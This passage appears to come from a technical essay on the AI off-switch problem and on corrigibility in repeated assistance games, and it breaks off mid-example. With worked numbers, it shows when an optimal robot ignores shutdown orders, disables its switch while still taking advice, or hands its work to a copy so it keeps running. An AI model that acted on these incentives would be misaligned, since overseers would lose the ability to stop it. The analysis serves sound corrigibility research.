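### A third answer

Freedman and Gleave call the two-answer channel "unrealistically small" and add a third answer, "wait", which lets the human tell the robot not to carry out the proposed action without telling it to shut off.

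Suppose again that a is harmful and the human knows the value of both actions. If b is good, she says "wait". The robot stays on, proposes b in the next round and earns her 99 in total. If she said "off" instead and the robot obeyed, she would get nothing, so she has a strong reason to say "wait". If b is harmful as well, she has no use for the robot and can say "off".

The new answer changes what the robot learns from "off". In the two-answer game, she said "off" to a harmful action whatever the value of b, so the robot still believed b was good with probability q. Now she would have said "wait" if b were good, so the robot can conclude from "off" that b is not good. It can still ignore the order and play the remaining 99 rounds, but its expected payoff from doing so falls from 99q to 0.

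With only two actions, "wait" gives the robot more information than the repair needs. The robot could infer that b is good, since there would otherwise be nothing to wait for, and carry it out without losing a round. With three or more actions, it would learn only that at least one of the others is good and would still need to ask which.

The repair depends heavily on the human knowing the value of everything the robot might still do. She has to consider the plants even when the robot has asked only about the papers. With 99 rounds left, if the robot thinks there is even a one-in-a-hundred chance that she has overlooked a good b, staying on is worth 0.99, and it again has a reason to ignore "off". A human who says "off" by mistake creates the same problem.

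It also depends on both players using the words in their ordinary sense. Suppose the human treats "wait" and "off" as interchangeable, and the robot stays on after either. Neither player could do better by changing behaviour alone, because the robot finds b just as quickly as before. The third word is then available but has no separate effect. If there is any real chance that the robot will obey "off", however, the human should avoid saying it while b is good, and the word regains its meaning. A designer could help by telling the human that "off" is final and by building the robot to expect her to use it that way.

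Even when these conditions hold, the repair gives the robot no positive reason to obey, because switching off and idling until the end of the game both earn 0. Freedman and Gleave claim only that the robot "has no incentive not to shut off". They add that a robot certain that its remaining actions are worth exactly 0 would be indifferent between shutting off and carrying them out. The repair is therefore a weak safeguard in the same way as the balanced shutdown button.

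A small running cost would break the tie in favour of obeying. If each round costs 0.01 in electricity, a robot that hears "off" and knows it has no useful work left does better to stop at once. In the two-answer game, the same cost would hardly matter against an expected payoff of 49.5. The third answer also solves the problem of the hidden fault. Because the human says "wait" when she dislikes a proposal and "off" when she dislikes having the robot on, a robot that gives any probability to a fault has a definite reason to obey "off". In both cases, obeying is worthwhile because shutdown achieves something that nothing else can, and the human has a separate word for everything else.

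### How mild the failure is

Freedman and Gleave consider some failures of corrigibility less serious than others. The robots in their examples that fail the strict test typically pause for more information or fall back on fairly cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal that led the human to say "off". Freedman and Gleave think this would avert immediate catastrophes and suggest that corrigibility "may fail gracefully". They propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and call for research on what "near-corrigible" or "sufficiently corrigible" behaviour would be, and whether anyone can bound the harm it allows.

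Part of this claim is easy to confirm in the hundred-round game. With a rational human, the robot never carries out *a* after she refuses it. As the earlier table shows, doing so is worse than doing nothing, however many rounds are left, because the human loses 1 and no new opportunities open up.

The claim that the robot pauses is weaker, because it holds only if b looks no better than idling. Suppose that a and b each have a 0.9 chance of being worth +1 and a 0.1 chance of being worth −5. Each is worth 0.4 on average, so the robot has no reason to propose one before the other. Say it proposes a and the human answers "off". If the robot idles and asks about b in the next round, it expects 0.9 × 99 = 89.1. If it carries out b immediately and then asks about it, it expects 0.4 + 89.1 = 89.5.

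The second course is better by 0.4, so the best robot responds to an order to shut off by doing something else that the human has never approved. One time in ten, this does her 5 units of harm. The robot has followed the rules of the game and maximised her expected utility, but few people would call this failing gracefully. A robot could be built to do nothing after any refusal, which would lower her expected utility by 0.4 in this example, but the shared payoff alone does not make a robot behave this way.

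Pausing is also safe only if the robot is harmless while idle. If the human wanted the robot off because of a hidden fault, the robot is still doing harm while it waits to ask again.

### Objections from the comments

Some readers questioned whether the game shows anything specific to assistance games. In the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave said that recent work by Rohin Shah and colleagues did not directly address corrigibility. That work was about the advantages of assistance games over *reward learning*, in which a system learns a reward function from people and then acts to maximise it. Shah replied that he had not seen obedience to shutdown as a difference between the two approaches, because the optimal policies for both would tend to avoid shutdown.

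The argument about future value supports him, because a system trained by reward learning also gives up its later rewards when it shuts off, whether or not it keeps asking questions. In the hundred-round game, the robot's reason to heed the human's answers protects the papers on the desk but doesn't make the robot shut off.

Another commenter welcomed the new assumptions as much more realistic and thought the original Off-Switch Game assumed away most of what makes the shutdown problem difficult. But the commenter doubted that slightly modified assistance games come close to being corrigible, and said they offer "a single level of corrigibility". The human can correct the robot's beliefs about what its objective should be, which improves on a robot with a fixed objective. Ideally, the commenter wanted an agent that people can correct at any level, including how it learns from corrections.

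The hundred-round game gives a simple example of the missing level. When the human refuses to have her papers cleared, she corrects the robot's belief about a. If she then notices that the robot has taken "off" to mean "not a", she has no move that corrects this too. The robot interprets her answers using the model of her behaviour that its designers gave it, so it interprets a second "off" in the same way as the first. The designers changed the interpretation in this one game by adding "wait", but the human still cannot change how the robot understands her from inside the game.

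The robot could start with several possible interpretations of "off" and learn which one she means. That would add a second level of correction but not cover every level, because the robot would still need some fixed rule for learning which interpretation is right. The commenter suspected that fixing assistance games one problem at a time might be the wrong approach, and that researchers may lack the mathematical tools to state what they want.

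Freedman answered that she had called only some of the disobedient behaviour in the post near-corrigible, such as a robot doing nothing until it has more information, and not assistance games in general. She agreed that this didn't show that the best robots always or even often behave this way, and she thought it worth finding out whether such behaviour forms a coherent class. The commenter accepted the clarification. The example with two promising actions suggests that the class would need a sharper boundary, since the same kind of robot pauses when b looks doubtful and acts when b looks good.

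Gleave gave a different argument for the middle ground. He doubted that strict corrigibility is attainable, or even desirable in an assistant, and saw it and the assistance game as two extremes. The goal of an assistance game is to get the human as much of what she wants as possible, while the goal of corrigibility is to avoid ever doing the wrong thing, even when the robot's model of the human is mistaken. He thought that practical systems need some of both and that no good theory yet combines them. The 99 units in the example illustrate his point, since they benefit the human if the robot has understood her but also lead it to stay on if it has not.

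Another suggestion in the comments was to look for a robot corrigible enough to improve itself. It would respond to criticism of its disobedience by editing itself to be more obedient, and successive corrections would bring it closer to full corrigibility. In the hundred-round game, the starting point matters. If only two answers are available, a robot that edited itself to obey every "off" would give up the 99q it expects from staying on after a refusal, so it has a reason to reject the edit. If "wait" is also available and the human knows the value of every action, the robot loses nothing by making the edit and has no reason to accept or resist it.

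## A switch the robot cannot refuse but can disable beforehand

The robot in the hundred-round game keeps its later rounds by ignoring an order to shut down. If the switch is binding, as in the original Off-Switch Game, the robot can keep them only by acting before the human presses it. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, describes a shutdown button that always works when pressed. An AI still has a reason to prevent the press if it expects to achieve more by running than people would achieve without it.

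Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley (2024) with the same conclusion. Thornley's agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent cares only about results, and not about tampering itself, it reliably prevents the press whenever it prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed.

In Thornley's model, a button left alone has a fixed chance of being pressed, whereas in the Off-Switch Game the human presses when the action is harmful, so the robot gains from leaving the switch in place. If there are more rounds to play, the robot has to weigh this gain against V, the future value it loses if she presses.

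### Adding a future to the original payoffs

The calculations below use invented numbers and do not appear in any of the papers. They add to the original payoff table a value V, which is what the later rounds are worth if the robot is still running, however today's action turns out. Suppose also that the robot cannot refuse the switch and that pressing it shuts the robot down permanently.

| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the action go ahead |
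|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U + V |
| Bypass | U + V | U + V |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that the human is *short-sighted*, meaning she judges only the proposed action. She presses the switch when U is negative and otherwise lets the robot proceed, as the rational human does in the original game.

Deferring and bypassing then lead to different results only when U is negative. In those cases deferring earns 0 and bypassing earns U + V. Averaging over them gives

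deferring − bypassing = Pr(U < 0) × (E[−U | U < 0] − V).

The term E[−U | U < 0] is the expected harm if the action is harmful. The robot does better to defer if this harm is greater than V, and to bypass the human if the harm is less than V. Switching itself off is never better than deferring, because V is at least 0 and the short-sighted human allows only actions that don't harm her.

Suppose the household robot proposes to water the plants. This is worth +1 to the owner with probability 0.9, but −1 with probability 0.1, because she may have watered them already. The harm in the bad case is 1, so the advantage of deferring is 0.1 × (1 − V). With no future to lose, V is 0 and deferring is better by 0.1. If V is 1, the two moves tie, and if V is 10, deferring is worse by 0.9.

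When V is 10, the robot would do better to bypass the owner even if it knew that she was about to press and that she was right about the plants. Overwatering them and staying on is worth −1 + 10 = 9 to her, while shutdown is worth 0. A rational human's press always produced the best outcome in the one-round game, but here it spares her 1 unit of harm and loses her 10 units of later work.

The probability of harm affects the size of the difference but not its sign. This undoes part of the original advice to designers, which drew on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' finding that a robot less sure of its objective has a stronger incentive to keep its off switch. With V at 10, raising the probability of overwatering from 0.1 to 0.4 changes the difference from −0.9 to −3.6, because the owner presses the switch more often and each press loses more value than it saves. A greater possible harm favors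 deferring. If overwatering did 20 units of damage, deferring would be better by 0.1 × (20 − 10) = 1.

Even a few remaining days can make V large enough for the robot to bypass the owner. Suppose the robot faces the same odds on each of ten days, nothing learned on one day helps on another, and a bypass blocks the switch for that day only. On the last day V is 0, so the robot defers and expects 0.9. On the ninth day V is 0.9, which is less than the possible harm of 1, so it defers again, though deferring gains it only 0.01. On the eighth day V is 1.71, and the robot bypasses the owner. V is larger still on the earlier days, so the robot defers only on the last two days.

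### Taking advice without accepting shutdown

In the original game, as Wängberg and colleagues describe it, the human's one reply both prevents the action and shuts the robot off. A robot with a future benefits from having the action prevented but loses by being shut off, so it would do even better if it could separate the two effects.

Suppose the robot disables the switch before announcing that it is about to water the plants. It leaves them alone if the owner objects. It then carries on with its later work. The table shows how this fourth move compares with the others when V is 10 and the owner is short-sighted.

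| Robot's move | Watering is worth +1 (0.9) | Watering is worth −1 (0.1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch but heed her verdict | 11 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Bypass | 11 | 9 | 10.8 |
| Defer | 11 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows differ by 0.1, which is the value of her advice: the chance of harm times its size. The top row beats deferring by 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is the expected loss from being open to shutdown: the chance of a press times V. A robot that defers gains 0.1 from her advice but loses an expected 1 from shutdown, so it ends up 0.9 behind one that bypasses her.

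Once the owner objects, the robot knows that watering would leave her worse off by 1 and that leaving the plants alone would do no harm, so she does not need a promise that it will heed her. But this gives the robot a reason only to skip the watering. If she wants to switch off the robot itself, the fourth move leaves her no way to do it.

For any positive V and any chance of harm, the fourth move beats deferring, even when deferring beats bypassing. When V is 0.5, bypassing earns 1.3, deferring 1.35, and the fourth move 1.4. A penalty for disabling the switch, which Hadfield-Menell's group mentions as a possible extension, would make deferring better than the fourth move only if it exceeded the expected loss from shutdown, which is 1 when V is 10.

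In a one-round game the fourth move earns 0.9, exactly as much as deferring, so the original game cannot distinguish a robot that takes advice from one that accepts shutdown. The tie does not appear in that game because the robot's only way to avoid the switch is to act without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also explicitly treats any choice not to defer as disabling the switch, and leaves the repeated version for later work. Theorem 1 establishes that an uncertain robot gains by consulting a rational human, but if the robot can consult her with the switch disabled, it no longer has a positive incentive to keep the switch working, even in one round.

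Others have described something close to the fourth move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated a robot that disables its switch, learns from another source, and then decides. Arbital lists a policy of avoiding shutdown, gathering as much evidence as possible, and then acting on it. The plant-watering robot can ask the owner, so it needs no other source.

Some recent models treat keeping the switch working as separate from deferring to the human. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the robot one reward for deferring to the human and another for preserving her access to the switch. It defines a switch as functional if the robot ends up shut down when it waits and the human replies "off". A robot that makes the fourth move waits for the reply but still fails this test.

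The two effects can also be separated on the human's side. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the human's message gives her preferences about the possible acts and her shutdown command as separate items. The "wait" answer in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* would serve the same purpose here. If the owner could forbid the watering without pressing the switch, a robot that deferred would also earn 10.9, and it would gain nothing by disabling the switch.

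A switch that shuts the robot down only temporarily also helps, because the robot then loses only the rounds it misses. If a press lowered the robot's future value by 0.5, from 10 to 9.5, deferring would again beat bypassing, by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. The fourth move would still beat deferring, also by 0.05.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) models a robot with two buttons. One lets the human pause the robot and restart it later, and the other destroys it permanently. While active, the robot can enable both buttons, only the pause button, or neither. The paper analyses the case where it allows pausing but prevents destruction. This robot has a different objective from the one in an assistance game, but it faces a similar choice between an interruption that preserves most of V and one that eliminates V.

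### A human who counts the later rounds

The short-sighted owner is partly to blame for the result, since she presses the switch even though this lowers her total payoff by 9. In a one-round game, judging the action is the same as judging the whole outcome, so there was no need to distinguish them in the original definition of a rational human. When there are later rounds, a human who wants the highest total payoff should be *far-sighted* and press only if U + V is negative.

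Theorem 1 then returns, with U + V in place of U. The incentive to defer is

Δ = E[max(U + V, 0)] − max(E[U + V], 0) ≥ 0.

The proof is the same as before. The incentive is positive if the robot thinks the total could be either positive or negative.

In the watering example with V at 10, however, the total is 11 or 9. The far-sighted owner never presses, so deferring and bypassing both earn 10.8, Δ is 0, and the robot has no incentive either way. It has a positive incentive to defer only if there is some chance of a harm larger than V. Suppose that one time in a hundred the water would reach an electrical socket and do 30 units of damage, and that the chance of ordinary overwatering is 0.09. The far-sighted owner presses only to prevent the accident, which avoids the 30 units of damage but loses the 10 units of V. Deferring is now better than bypassing by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. With a short-sighted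 owner it would still be worse by 0.61, because she would also press over ordinary overwatering.

The drawback of this repair is that the far-sighted owner lets the robot overwater the plants. Stopping it would save her 1 but lose her 10, so she approves an action she knows is bad in order to keep the robot on. Her approval now shows only that the action's harm is no more than V, which is less informative the more useful the robot is. With V at 100, she would accept an action that did her 99 in harm.

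In the example without the electrical accident, she approves every proposal, so the robot learns nothing from her answer. Before asking, it gives watering a 0.9 chance of being good, and it should still do so after she approves. A robot that concluded from her approval that watering is good, as it could in the one-round game, would be wrong one time in ten.

The theorem holds again only for the original three moves. If the robot makes the fourth move, disabling the switch and making it clear that her verdict decides only about the plants, the far-sighted owner can refuse the watering without losing the 10 units from its future work. This move yields 10.9, against 10.8 for deferring. More generally, max(U, 0) + V is never less than max(U + V, 0) when V is at least 0, so the fourth move is never worse than deferring to a far-sighted human, and it is better whenever V is positive and she might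 want to refuse the action.

Far-sightedness thus removes the reason to bypass her but leaves a reason to disable the switch.

### Leaving the order alone and obeying it

A robot can defeat an order to shut down in two ways. It can stop the order from being given or taking effect, or it can receive the order and disobey. Carey and Everitt (2023) distinguish the two in the framework they built in *Human Control*. In it, the robot makes a decision, the human either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the robot makes a second decision. Whether the robot shuts down is a further event, and the human's utility depends on the result.

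Nalisnick, in *The Off-Switch Problem*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam, labels the first two steps as traditional technology. The extra step is the robot's second decision, when it must agree to shut down, and the hundred-round game can fail there. With a binding switch, the request shuts the robot down regardless of its second decision, as when somebody pulls the plug. The only danger then is in the robot's first decision.

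Carey and Everitt cover games with many rounds by treating each moment as its own three-step problem. The current decision counts as the robot's second decision, and everything it did earlier counts as its first. V becomes part of the human's utility from letting the robot continue.

The main example is a chatbot that its designers trained to keep people talking. It can shape the conversation in ways that influence whether the user asks it to stop. If she does ask, it can open a new chat window and carry on. A well-behaved chatbot has to avoid both.

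Several definitions follow from this.

- *Obedience* means that the robot is certain to shut down if the human requests it. This must hold even for requests she would not normally make. Formally, one imagines setting her request to "off" by hand and checks that shutdown follows.
- *Vigilance* belongs to the human. She is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the robot continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down. She may also request it when there is no need.
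- *Caution* means that shutting the robot down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level.
- *Shutdown instructability*, their version of corrigibility, combines the three. The robot is obedient and cautious, and its behaviour ensures that the human is vigilant.
- *Shutdown alignment* means that the robot is certain to shut down whenever continuing would be worse for the human in expectation, on the information she has. It need not wait for her request or take any notice of it.
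- *Non-obstruction* asks what would happen if the human's values changed, and her behaviour with them. A robot is non-obstructive if, under every change considered, she would still do at least as well with it as she would by shutting it down.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way of modifying an AI's goal that secures obedience but leaves vigilance and caution to the goal being modified.

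Any shutdown-instructable robot leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0. She asks it to shut down whenever continuing would be worse, and it does. She therefore does at least as well as if she had shut it down every time, and caution guarantees that always shutting it down has an expected utility of at least 0.

Caution is required because a robot could otherwise obey every order and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for instance by arranging for the owner's food to spoil if it stops. A vigilant owner would then have no reason to request shutdown. The requirement does not affect a robot that is merely useful. In the watering example, shutdown leaves the owner at 0, so the robot is cautious, but a far-sighted owner still puts up with a harmful action to keep the robot's future work.

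Both kinds of owner are vigilant by this definition. The far-sighted owner presses the switch only when she needs to, and the short-sighted owner presses it more often, which the definition permits. The robot's three active moves can therefore be compared directly, again with V at 10 and a short-sighted owner.

| Robot's move | Expected payoff | Obedient | Shutdown instructable | Shutdown aligned | Non-obstructive |
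|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | 9.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bypass | 10.8 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Disable the switch but heed her verdict | 10.9 | No | No | Yes | No |

All three moves are shutdown aligned, but only because this owner is never better off shutting the robot down. Shutdown alignment is easy to satisfy when V is large, and satisfying it does not show that the robot would stop if she needed it to.

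Non-obstruction shows the difference. Suppose the owner's circumstances change so that the robot's later rounds would give her −20 instead of 10, but the robot behaves as before. She now wants it off immediately. If the robot defers to her, she presses the switch and gets 0. If it bypasses her, she expects −19.2. If it disables the switch but takes her advice on watering the plants, she expects −19.1, which is only 0.1 better, and she still cannot turn the robot off.

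Carey and Everitt prove that this pattern is general. A robot is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves her as vigilant as before. Turner proposed non-obstruction as an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. Michael Dennis conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction, and the theorem partly confirms this.

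Shutdown alignment gives no such guarantee. One version of the chatbot manipulates the user into making the wrong request and then does the opposite of what she says. It stops when she would really want it to, so it is shutdown aligned. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, its behavior would give her −1, whereas shutdown would give her 0. An aligned robot does have to follow her instructions, at least those that come up in practice, if it is cautious, can control its own shutdown, does not always shut down anyway, and is so unsure about her values that it needs her request.

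For a designer, the table leaves a choice between the highest payoff and a robot that the owner can always stop. Carey and Everitt propose to make obedience, vigilance and caution fixed constraints, and to let the robot choose the best policy that meets them. In the watering example, that policy is to defer. It costs the owner an expected 1 unit compared with the fourth move, and in return the switch still works if the robot is wrong about V. (Paying the robot for its lost rounds is another way to stop V from deciding the matter.)

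They concede that the proposal is hard to apply directly, because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. A designer who could write down that utility could build a robot to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or a preference for small and reversible effects.

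To obey, the robot needs a definition of shutdown, though it does not need to know the owner's values. For Carey and Everitt, a robot has shut down only when any agents it has created have shut down too. Suppose the household robot hands its later work to an equally capable copy before it asks about the plants. The owner refuses and presses the switch, and the original robot stops. The copy then earns the 10 units, so the expected payoff is 10.9, the same as for disabling the switch. Neither robot has tampered with the switch or ignored a request, but the owner still has a machine running that she cannot turn off.

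## A human who makes mistakes or lacks information

People misjudge proposals, and they often know less about a robot's surroundings than the robot does. Both problems weaken the case for deferring to them, even in a single round. A wrong decision does more harm when there are further rounds, because a permanent off switch ends the robot's run even if its owner pressed it by mistake.

### Noise in the human's choice

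Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and a toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with its driving. The argument depends on the child's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

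They model imperfect judgement with a *noisily rational* human, who usually picks the better option and makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

Here β is the amount of noise. As β approaches 0, she becomes the rational human of Theorem 1. As β grows, her choice approaches a coin toss whatever U is. When β is 1, she approves an action worth +4 about 98% of the time and an action worth +0.5 only 62% of the time. (Other papers, such as *Human irrationality* (2021), use β for the opposite quantity, so that a larger β means a more rational human.)

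Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive to defer when its belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

Δ = σ² E[π̇] − |μ| Pr(C).

- μ is the average of the robot's belief, and |μ| is its size without the sign. It measures how much better the robot's own best guess looks than the alternative.
- σ² is the variance of the belief, which is larger when the robot is less sure.
- π̇ is the slope of π, the rate at which the human's probability of approving rises as U rises. E[π̇] is the average slope under the robot's belief.
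- C is the event that the human corrects the robot by overriding what it would have done on its own. If μ is positive, she corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, she corrects it by letting the action go ahead.

The proof uses a property of the normal distribution, that E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)] for any smooth, well-behaved function f. Deferring earns U when the human approves and 0 otherwise, so it is worth E[U π(U)], which by this property equals μE[π] + σ²E[π̇]. If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to bypass the human, which earns μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π̇] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human presses the off switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is shutdown, which earns 0, and the formula follows directly.

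The robot would expect to lose |μ| Pr(C) if the corrections were independent of U, and it gains σ²E[π̇] because they depend on U. The table shows the balance for a belief centred on 1, calculated from the formula.

| Spread of the belief (σ) | Δ with a rational human | Δ with noise β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 |

The same noise slightly weakens an unsure robot's incentive to defer but gives a more confident robot an incentive not to. In the bottom row, the robot gains 0.178 from the link between the human's answer and U but loses 0.303 to corrections. The toddler is a more extreme case, with a smaller σ and a larger β. If μ is 0, the loss from corrections is also 0, and deferring is best at any finite level of noise.

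Deferring can be best only if E[π̇] is positive. It is close to 0 for a person who presses the off switch almost every time, because the robot learns very little from her choice, and it can be negative for a person who tends to stop good actions and approve harmful ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a version where the robot receives a noisy estimate of each customer's utility, and found that it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Because σ² multiplies the gain, a designer might try to offset a customer's mistakes by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants, but in that version this would reduce the value the robot produces. Strengthening the robot's incentive to defer reduced that value more sharply when it had more actions to choose from.

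*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* simulates the opposite error, in which a robot has no measure of its own uncertainty. In each of 1,000 runs, the human sent the robot 30 noisy comparisons between options, and the robot then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. A robot that used a single best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three other methods kept a measure of uncertainty and led to decisions that differed little from one another.

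### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

The rule with β assumes that people are as likely to stop an action worth +2 as to approve one worth −2. A nervous owner might stop far too much and approve almost nothing harmful. Wängberg and colleagues drop both this rule and the normal distribution. They calculate the robot's best move from five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, its average benefit g if it is good, its average harm h if it is harmful, and the human's probability of answering correctly in each case, r₊ for good actions and r₋ for harmful ones. Deferring is then worth

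p r₊ g − (1 − p)(1 − r₋) h.

(The theorem as printed has r₋ where this formula has 1 − r₋, but its proof has the version given here.) Bypassing is worth pg − (1 − p)h, so deferring is better by (1 − p) r₋ h − p(1 − r₊)g, which is the harm that correct refusals prevent minus the benefit that wrong refusals prevent.

In the example of the papers on the desk, g is 4, h is 3 and p is 0.6. Suppose the owner answers wrongly 10% of the time in both cases. Her correct refusals save 0.4 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.08 and her wrong ones lose 0.6 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.24, so Δ is 0.84, down from 1.2 with a rational owner. If the robot is 90% sure that the papers are rubbish, the saving falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 0.36, so Δ is −0.09 and the robot does better to clear the desk without asking.

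Wängberg and colleagues model a mistaken human as a rational player whose utility function is, with some probability, the exact opposite of her real one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* criticises this as counterintuitive, since people who make mistakes are rarely trying to do as badly as possible. But the human has only two possible answers, so a wrong answer is the same whatever caused it, and the assumption does not distort the calculation.

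More seriously, the five numbers suffice only if the owner is equally reliable about large and small stakes. Suppose good actions are worth +1 or +9 equally often, and she approves half of those worth +1 and all of those worth +9. She is right 75% of the time and the average benefit is 5, so the formula gives 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 for a good action. The true value is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.75, because she makes mistakes only on the actions worth +1. The formula therefore undervalues deferring to a noisily rational human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake.

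### One wrong order and a hundred rounds

The calculations here do not come from the papers. Suppose a robot has a useful task worth +1 in every round, asks its owner before each one, and always obeys. The owner wrongly says "off" 10% of the time, and shutdown is permanent. In a one-round game, her mistakes reduce the expected payoff from 1 to 0.9. In a hundred-round game, the robot completes the task in round k only if she has made no mistake in any of the first k rounds, which has probability 0.9ᵏ. Adding these probabilities gives an expected payoff of about 9 instead of 100, so the same error rate that reduces the payoff by 10% in one round reduces it by about 90% over a hundred.

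If "off" is a shutdown request, the robot can avoid the loss from a mistaken shutdown by ignoring the order, so it has to estimate how likely the human is to be wrong. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, the answer "wait" removed the incentive to ignore "off" because a rational human would never say "off" while a useful action remained. Suppose instead that the human sometimes makes mistakes, and the robot thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a useful action remains. If none does, she always says "off". If one does, she says "wait" 90% of the time and "off" by mistake 10%.

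After one "off", the chance that a useful action remains is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/11.

If the order to switch off comes in the first of a hundred rounds and the useful action is worth +1 a round, staying on for the other 99 rounds has an expected value of 99 × 1/11 = 9. Obeying has a value of 0, so the robot stays on, even though there is a 10/11 chance that the human was right to want it off.

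Suppose the robot asks again in the next round and she repeats the order. If her mistakes are independent, like slips of attention, she makes two in a row only 1% of the time, so the chance that a useful action remains falls to 1/101. The third column of the table shows how quickly the value of staying on then falls.

| Orders heard | Rounds left | Value if mistakes are independent | Value if one fixed mistake explains every order |
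|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 98 | 0.97 | 8.91 |
| 3 | 97 | 0.10 | 8.82 |

The value never quite reaches 0, so a robot that loses nothing by idling never has a strict reason to obey. But each time she repeats the order, it takes much less harm from staying on to make obeying the better choice. Suppose staying on for one more round does D units of harm whenever her order was right, and that this round is enough to find the useful action if there is one. Staying on is then worthwhile if D is below 9.9 after the first order, 0.98 after the second, and about 0.1 after the third. A person can therefore stop this robot by repeating herself, at least if being on does some harm when she wants it off.

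Asking again does not help if the human's mistake is systematic. She might wrongly believe that the robot has finished all its useful work, and so say "off" however often it asked. Repeated orders would then give the robot no more evidence than the first. The chance that a useful action remains would stay at 1/11, and its value would fall only because fewer rounds were left.

People do make consistent mistakes. *Human irrationality* models optimists and pessimists, who consistently overestimate or underestimate their chance of good outcomes. A pessimistic owner would expect every new task to go wrong. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that noisy-rationality models fail when people's departures from the best choice are consistent over time. Laidlaw and Dragan instead predict a person's whole policy, or her rule for choosing in every situation, and use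 her early choices to predict her later ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly finds noisy rationality too narrow to cover all the ways people fail to act in their own interest.

Even a small suspicion that the human's errors are systematic makes repeated orders much less persuasive. Suppose the robot gives a 90% chance to independent slips and a 10% chance to one misconception that governs all her answers. In both cases, the chance of a wrong "off" in any single round is 10%. After three orders, staying on is worth about 1.05, ten times as much as it would be with independent slips alone. Further orders cannot push the chance that the action is useful below about 1%. To lower it further, the robot would need evidence from a source that does not share her misconception, such as a second person.

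If the robot's probabilities are right, ignoring the human and staying on earns her more on average, so it is not a mistake in terms of the shared payoff. One commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post argued that human irrationality does little damage if the robot knows exactly how she is irrational, and that the serious problems arise when its model of her is wrong.

### Asking about smaller steps

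Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes as the game gets longer, because in their version the human may have to judge a conditional plan that covers many rounds. They suggest she might approve a good plan 90% of the time and mistakenly order a shutdown the other 10%. As the plan gets longer and more complicated, her verdict becomes less reliable, and an optimal robot has more reason to disregard it.

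Their remedy is to have her approve only plans in which the robot asks again before every small action. She can see that a plan has this form without working out its value. If each action is small and simple enough for her to judge accurately, it is reasonable to treat her as rational again. Freedman and Gleave call this an ad hoc workaround, and it takes up her time with a great many questions.

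Asking the human about small actions is a remedy only if she very rarely misjudges them. Suppose she misjudges one step in a hundred, and her verdict on a hundred-step plan is correct only if she judges every step correctly. She then gets the plan right 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Asking her about each step separately still leaves a 63% chance of at least one mistake. The robot loses one step if she wrongly says "wait", but it loses the rest of the run if she wrongly says "off" and it obeys. Asking about each step therefore limits the damage from her mistakes only if she can refuse a step without switching the robot off.

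The same commenter objected that small actions may be impossible to understand. A person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection could inspect every one without knowing what they would do together. A much more capable AI might understand the consequences perfectly well. Her approval of each bit would then be almost no evidence of whether the result was good for her.

One of the post's authors shared the concern and replied that finding the right scale in general is an unsolved problem for reward learning. The original paper on assistance games treats "make paperclips" as a single action, which people can judge because it is at a natural scale for them. A larger action would be building and operating a paperclip factory, and a smaller one would be bending a piece of wire or sending one bit to a robot arm.

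### What the robot knows and the human does not

A human may find a decision hard to judge because they lack information, which is a different problem from faulty reasoning. Garber and colleagues isolate the lack of information in the Partially Observable Off-Switch Game, where both players are rational but each sees only part of the situation.

In the main example, a person wants help deleting some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant obtains code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. The table lists the value of running the code in each case. Not running it is worth 0.

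| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

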